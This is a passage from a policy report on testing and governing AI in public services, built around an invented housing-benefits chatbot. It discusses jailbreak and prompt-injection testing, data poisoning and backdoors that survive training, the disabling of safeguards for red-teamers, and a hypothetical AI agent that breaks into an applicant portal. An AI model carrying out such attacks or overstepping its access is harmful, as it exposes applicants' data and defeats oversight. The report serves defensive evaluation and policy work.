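US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, and two of the five ratios are below that. The data didn't include qualifications or experience, so Galdón-Clavell couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the platform, the staff or differences between candidates. The audit still shows the agency specific places to look, which the hiring total would not.

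Very small groups need different treatment. The Barcelona data contained only 285 entries for non-binary candidates. About ten led to a shortlist, compared with about 34 if the men's rate had applied. With so few cases the size of the gap is uncertain, but somebody could read all 285 files. The data included nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, or somebody may have removed them from the data. Comparing error rates among applicants can't detect people missing from the records, so the housing office should also compare its applicants with the population it is meant to serve.

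These gaps change over time. Between 2017 and 2022, the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. Shortlisting rates for both sexes also roughly halved. That alone would have cut the gap to a little over 3 points, so the balance probably did improve. Galdón-Clavell uses this change to argue for continuous monitoring, since an audit in either year would have given a misleading picture of the other.

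Equal error rates can still cause unequal harm. Robodebt's formula produced wrong results for people with irregular work, but was harmless for those with a steady wage. The scheme also went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year and left people to disprove the debt, which was hardest for anyone who had moved often or lost old payslips. The Royal Commission recommended that staff record circumstances that make it difficult for a person to respond, and that this record never expire automatically.

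The housing office should therefore break down both the error rate and the time to correct each case by group. If it reopens cases only when people complain, those who write confident letters in English will get their money first. If two families are wrongly refused the same £500 a month, the one without savings may lose its home before the office reaches its file. Once the office has traced the affected cases, it should start with the families already behind on their rent.

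## Who should test, and how results can be shared

Testers of the invented housing service need access to its systems, skill in attacking them, knowledge of housing rules and enough independence to report bad news. An agency is unlikely to find all of these in one organisation. The table roughly describes the usual candidates, though individual teams vary widely.

| Who tests | Access | Skill in attacks | Independence | Knowledge of the service |
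|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | Its own instructions, documents, logs and staff, but seldom the model's weights | Usually low | Low, since it chose the system | High |
| A central digital team | Much the same, if the agency cooperates | Moderate to high | Moderate | Moderate |
| A national AI institute | Whatever companies and agencies agree to give | High | High, unless it fears losing that access | Low |
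| A public auditor | Often a legal right to see files | Usually low | High | Moderate |
| A university | The public version, unless invited in | High | High, unless the supplier pays | Low |
| The supplier | Everything about the model, little about the agency | High | Low | Low |

A supplier can mislead a buyer without lying, by publishing only its best test result. Suppose 10% of attacks on a chatbot succeed, and its supplier runs ten tests of 100 attacks each. The results will vary by chance, and the lowest attack success rate of the ten will, on average, be less than 6%. If the supplier publishes only that result, the agency will expect little more than half the true number of failures. The agency can prevent this by writing the test plan into the contract before testing starts and asking for every result.

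Independent testers who lack access can produce equally misleading results. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent body, cleared Australia's Robodebt scheme after an official misled it. Public auditors with a right to see files can check whether a test took place as described, although few could run a jailbreak test themselves. University researchers could run one, but they may break a chatbot's terms of use if they attack it without an invitation.

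A sensible split for the housing office would have the supplier check the training data, since only the supplier can see it. Caseworkers and a benefits lawyer would write the rules for what counts as a failure. A central digital team would run the attacks, because a team that tests 20 services gets more practice than an agency that tests only its own. An auditor would then pick a few results at random and ask for those tests to be rerun.

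### What national AI institutes do now

The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its US counterpart, mostly publish work on new models from the leading companies. This work can involve unusually deep access. OpenAI says that in 2025 it gave the UK institute unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some defences so the testers could examine others separately, and disabled the system that bans abusive accounts.

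The two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Testing the whole product exposed settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. By the end, the institute found that developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. This account comes from OpenAI, whose product was being tested, but the company had no obvious reason to invent faults in its own safeguards.

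Few public services could get that much attention. US agencies reported 445 high-impact uses of AI in 2025. If testing each one took two people four weeks, testing them all once would occupy about 77 people for a year. An institute would do more good by writing test methods, training central teams and checking a sample of their work. It would keep its own testers for the few services where a failure could be disastrous.

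The institutes have done some work closer to public services. The British institute red-teamed GOV.UK Chat, CAISI helped to analyse a prompt-injection competition on simulated agents, and Singapore's IMDA held its challenge on simulated applications. NIST and the Department of Homeland Security go further for identity checks, running many vendors' products on the same faces or documents. There seems to be no comparable testing of benefits chatbots.

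Agencies also can't count on learning much from government work on frontier models. A new US process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, but many of its details are confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*).

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most specific legal duty to resist the attacks covered here. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also limit feedback loops, such as when a fraud-scoring system learns from caseworkers' biased decisions.

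Nowak (2026) points out in *AllotNet* that high-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits. If the invented housing service were in the EU, an assistant that recommends approval or refusal would probably count as high-risk, but a chatbot that only explains the rules probably wouldn't. The fraud score is harder to classify because it determines who gets investigated, not who is eligible.

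These duties don't apply to high-risk uses of this kind until 2 December 2027, under an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. For systems already in service by then, public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change makes the duties apply sooner. An eligibility tool that goes live in November 2027 could therefore run for more than two and a half years without meeting Article 15.

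One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the law. Until there is a standard for robustness, a supplier and an agency can reasonably disagree about what level of robustness is "appropriate".

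Article 15 also leaves gaps. It requires suppliers to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but not how often attacks succeed. It doesn't mention jailbreaks by name. Its main cybersecurity duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and a supplier might argue that an applicant logged in to the chatbot is an authorised user. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in these provisions. An agency that wants attack results should therefore ask for them in its contract.

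The 2026 amendments give some testers better access. The Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model. It can order a company to open a system for inspection and to keep relevant data, and can appoint independent experts. A national authority would supervise the housing assistant instead if a contractor built it on someone else's model. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the national authority for documents they need, so an equality body investigating wrongful refusals could request the supplier's test results.

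### Rules and contracts in the US and UK

The US federal government relies mainly on instructions to its agencies and on contract terms. OMB's 2025 memo M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI uses before launch, with tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency that can't see the model or its data must test another way, such as by querying the service and observing the answers, or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results back.

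The memo also advises agencies to make sure that suppliers don't train on the test data, which is difficult once a supplier has it. Querying the service directly is better than handing over the data, although the supplier may still be able to read the questions in its logs. The housing office should write new questions for each round or have the contract bar the supplier from keeping the questions.

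If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must safely stop using it, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer has to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still justified. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows, so outsiders can see which requirements it has set aside. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the requirements if the officer approves them.

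Much depends on whether an agency labels a use of AI high-impact. Under the memo, a use can qualify even if a person oversees the decision, but agencies have a lot of room to decide that it doesn't. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's human-resources agency believes AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category. A housing agency could make the same argument about a tool that helps evaluate claims.

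Contracts can fill some of these gaps. In a separate memo, OMB tells agencies to get documents from AI suppliers, including benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Accuracy and bias scores don't show how a chatbot responds to a jailbreak, so agencies should also ask for the results of attack tests.

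GSA has also issued a contract clause on AI ahead of formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), effective 19 October (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). A June draft covered the protection of government data in language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). According to a summary by PubKGroup, the draft would have barred suppliers from training models on that data and required them to report incidents within 72 hours. The final version includes changes that industry groups had asked for, so an agency should check the reporting deadline in its own contract.

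The UK relies more on guidance and publication. Central government departments must publish a transparency record for algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with people. GOV.UK Chat's record contains a general verdict on jailbreaks. Readers can't compare it with another service's verdict without knowing how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were and which version they attacked.

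### How much to publish

Publication lets other people find mistakes. Maple and colleagues published their judge's error rates, so anyone can work out that those rates don't fit the results of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues could read the supposedly harmful prompts, so they could show that many were harmless. Secrecy also hurts buyers, such as agencies whose document checkers the Department of Homeland Security tested under code numbers.

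However, attackers can copy published prompts, and suppliers can train on them. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, an analysis that found most public benchmarks have almost no useful life.

Testers who keep part of a test secret can detect whether a supplier has trained its system on the published part. MLCommons divides its general safety benchmark, which has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, into a public practice set and a private official set. The housing office could do the same with 200 jailbreak prompts by publishing 100 chosen at random and keeping the rest secret. If the next version of the chatbot fails on 1% of the published prompts and 15% of the secret ones, the supplier has probably trained it on the published prompts.

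For its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons takes a middle course:

- It publishes each model's overall grade and resilience gap. Results by hazard and by type of attack are available only as averages across all the models.
- It publishes the scoring rules and the judge's measured error rates.
- It withholds the exact attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code and the judge's detailed settings. Authorised auditors and researchers can see these, along with the models' responses, under controlled conditions.

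Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst harm that each item could realistically cause. They withheld each model's results on single hazards because those results come from only 24 requests per hazard and a judge that makes too many mistakes. MLCommons will wait to publish them until it can give proper margins of error.

This is a reasonable compromise for a test that covers weapons and violent crime, but an agency can't use the public results to find out which of two models is more likely to violate people's privacy. MLCommons also decides which outsiders can scrutinise the test. One of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code, but a review from outside the consortium would be more convincing.

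A housing office can be more open about most of its tests, because advice on savings is less dangerous than advice on weapons. It could publish the failure rate for each type of attack, give the prompts to auditors and other agencies, and describe a weakness in detail after fixing it. It should keep a forging method secret for longer if other agencies' checkers can't detect it yet.

Outsiders will find weaknesses too, and they need somewhere to report them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have broadly welcomed programmes in which AI companies invite such reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They recommend that a company define the scope clearly, fix known weaknesses first, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. They also warn that sorting the reports can take a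 lot of work.

They leave open how to judge a weakness without knowing where the model is used. An agency can answer this better than an AI company can, because it knows, for example, whether its chatbot can see applicants' addresses.

### Reporting real incidents

Agencies also need to hear quickly about real failures, including those that start in somebody else's system. Suppose an AI company's agent, while working for another customer, breaks into the example housing service's applicant portal in June, and the company doesn't tell the office until September. For those three months, the office can't warn the applicants whose data the agent saw. Testing the office's own AI tools would not have revealed the breach, because none of them failed.

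A delay like that is most harmful when the fault is still active. At 11 wrong decisions a day, the hypothetical housing service would make 33 wrong decisions in 72 hours and 990 in 90 days.

The reporting duties described so far might not prevent such a delay. A contract clause such as GSA's makes suppliers report to their customers, but an AI product can harm a public body that never bought it. In the EU, suppliers of high-risk systems that the AI Office oversees must report serious incidents to it, and it must promptly inform the national authority. A general-purpose agent may not count as high-risk, so this rule might not require its developer to report a breach like the one in the example.

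The housing office can at least write good reporting terms into its own contracts. The deadline for reporting an incident should run from when the supplier first suspects a problem, because confirming the cause can take months. The first report can be short and say when the incident began, which version was involved, whose data was affected and whether the incident is continuing. The office should also publish an address for reports from companies and researchers it has no contract with, and warn other agencies that use the same model.

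### Proposals for new programmes

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government fund regular red-team exercises against AI developers. They cite as a precedent Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 Defense Department exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The team exposed such weak defences that the results helped lead to the creation of what became US Cyber Command.

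In the new exercises, intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, and private security firms would try to sabotage or poison models on separate test equipment. The firms would begin with full access and lose some of their advantages each round, which would show how strong the defences have to be to stop them. One or two developers would volunteer at first. By the third year, the exercises could be compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

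These exercises would cover attacks that a housing office cannot test. But Banerjee and Aarne don't know how to red-team the poisoning of a model's first training stage, partly because later training might remove the poison. Hu and colleagues planted backdoors at that stage that survived, so the exercises could miss a serious threat. The results would be classified, but the participating companies would receive anonymised lessons. The agencies that buy the models should receive those lessons too.

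The second proposal is a set of voluntary NIST security standards with three levels. The lowest would protect against groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest against states that can use 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. Most benefit fraudsters would probably be less capable than the attackers covered by even the lowest level. The standards would help a housing office most by including a method for proving which model version and instructions are producing the answers a user receives. The office would then know at once when an update had made its test results out of date.

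Banerjee and Aarne also propose a centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies warn one another about attacks. They want explicit legal protection for this because competition law may stop rival companies from sharing details of data poisoning. The government's AI plan includes a similar centre for critical infrastructure. Neither centre has an obvious place for a benefits office that finds hidden instructions in a tenancy agreement. Adding benefits agencies would cost little and would let them warn other offices that may be receiving the same text.

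Finally, they recommend new government research programmes, including one on detecting poisoned models and one on protecting the computers that train and run AI models. In the first, one team would hide a fault in a model and another would try to find it. Results from IARPA's TrojAI programme support that design, because detectors tuned to one set of models often did poorly on the next. Such research could take years to produce tools that an agency can use.

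All four proposals focus on AI developers, and none would show whether the housing chatbot gives the right income limit. If money is short, the government should start with proof of the model version and with the warning centre, because ordinary agencies could use both soon.

### A minimum test record

Agencies can combine their results only if they record the same things. Several governments already have a process or record that could include a common form. In the US, M-25-21 assigns a council of federal chief AI officers to develop shared templates. The European Commission has to publish a template for monitoring high-risk systems by 2 September 2027, and the UK could extend its transparency records.

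Seven entries would be enough to start with. The example below describes an invented jailbreak test of the housing chatbot.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System version | Supplier's model release of 12 November 2026; instructions version 14; guardrails version 6; guidance pages as of 20 November |
| Threat model | Members of the public who know published attacks but nothing about the guardrails, and want help hiding savings; an attack succeeds if the chatbot explains a method that would work |
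| Baseline | Unacceptable answers to 2 of 100 plain requests; 20 of 500 ordinary questions answered wrongly or refused |
| Attempts | The same 100 requests, each sent once with each of ten attacks, for 1,000 responses |
| Judge error | In a random sample of 300 responses checked by people, the judge missed 3 of 30 failures and wrongly flagged 5 of 270 acceptable answers |
| Result | About 10% of responses unacceptable after correction (95% interval 6% to 15%); resilience gap 8 points; most successful attack 31% |
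| Expiry date | 31 January 2027, or the next change to the model, instructions or guardrails |

The public version can leave out the attack prompts, provided that auditors and other agencies can get them.

Suppose ten agencies use the same version of a chatbot, and each attacks it 300 times without success. Each agency alone can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Pooling their 3,000 attempts lowers that limit to 0.1%, as long as the threat models match and the agencies used different attacks. If all ten sent the same 300 prompts, they would learn little more than one agency could alone. Each agency should also file its record before the test begins, with the result left blank, because a collection of only the good results would make every chatbot look safe.
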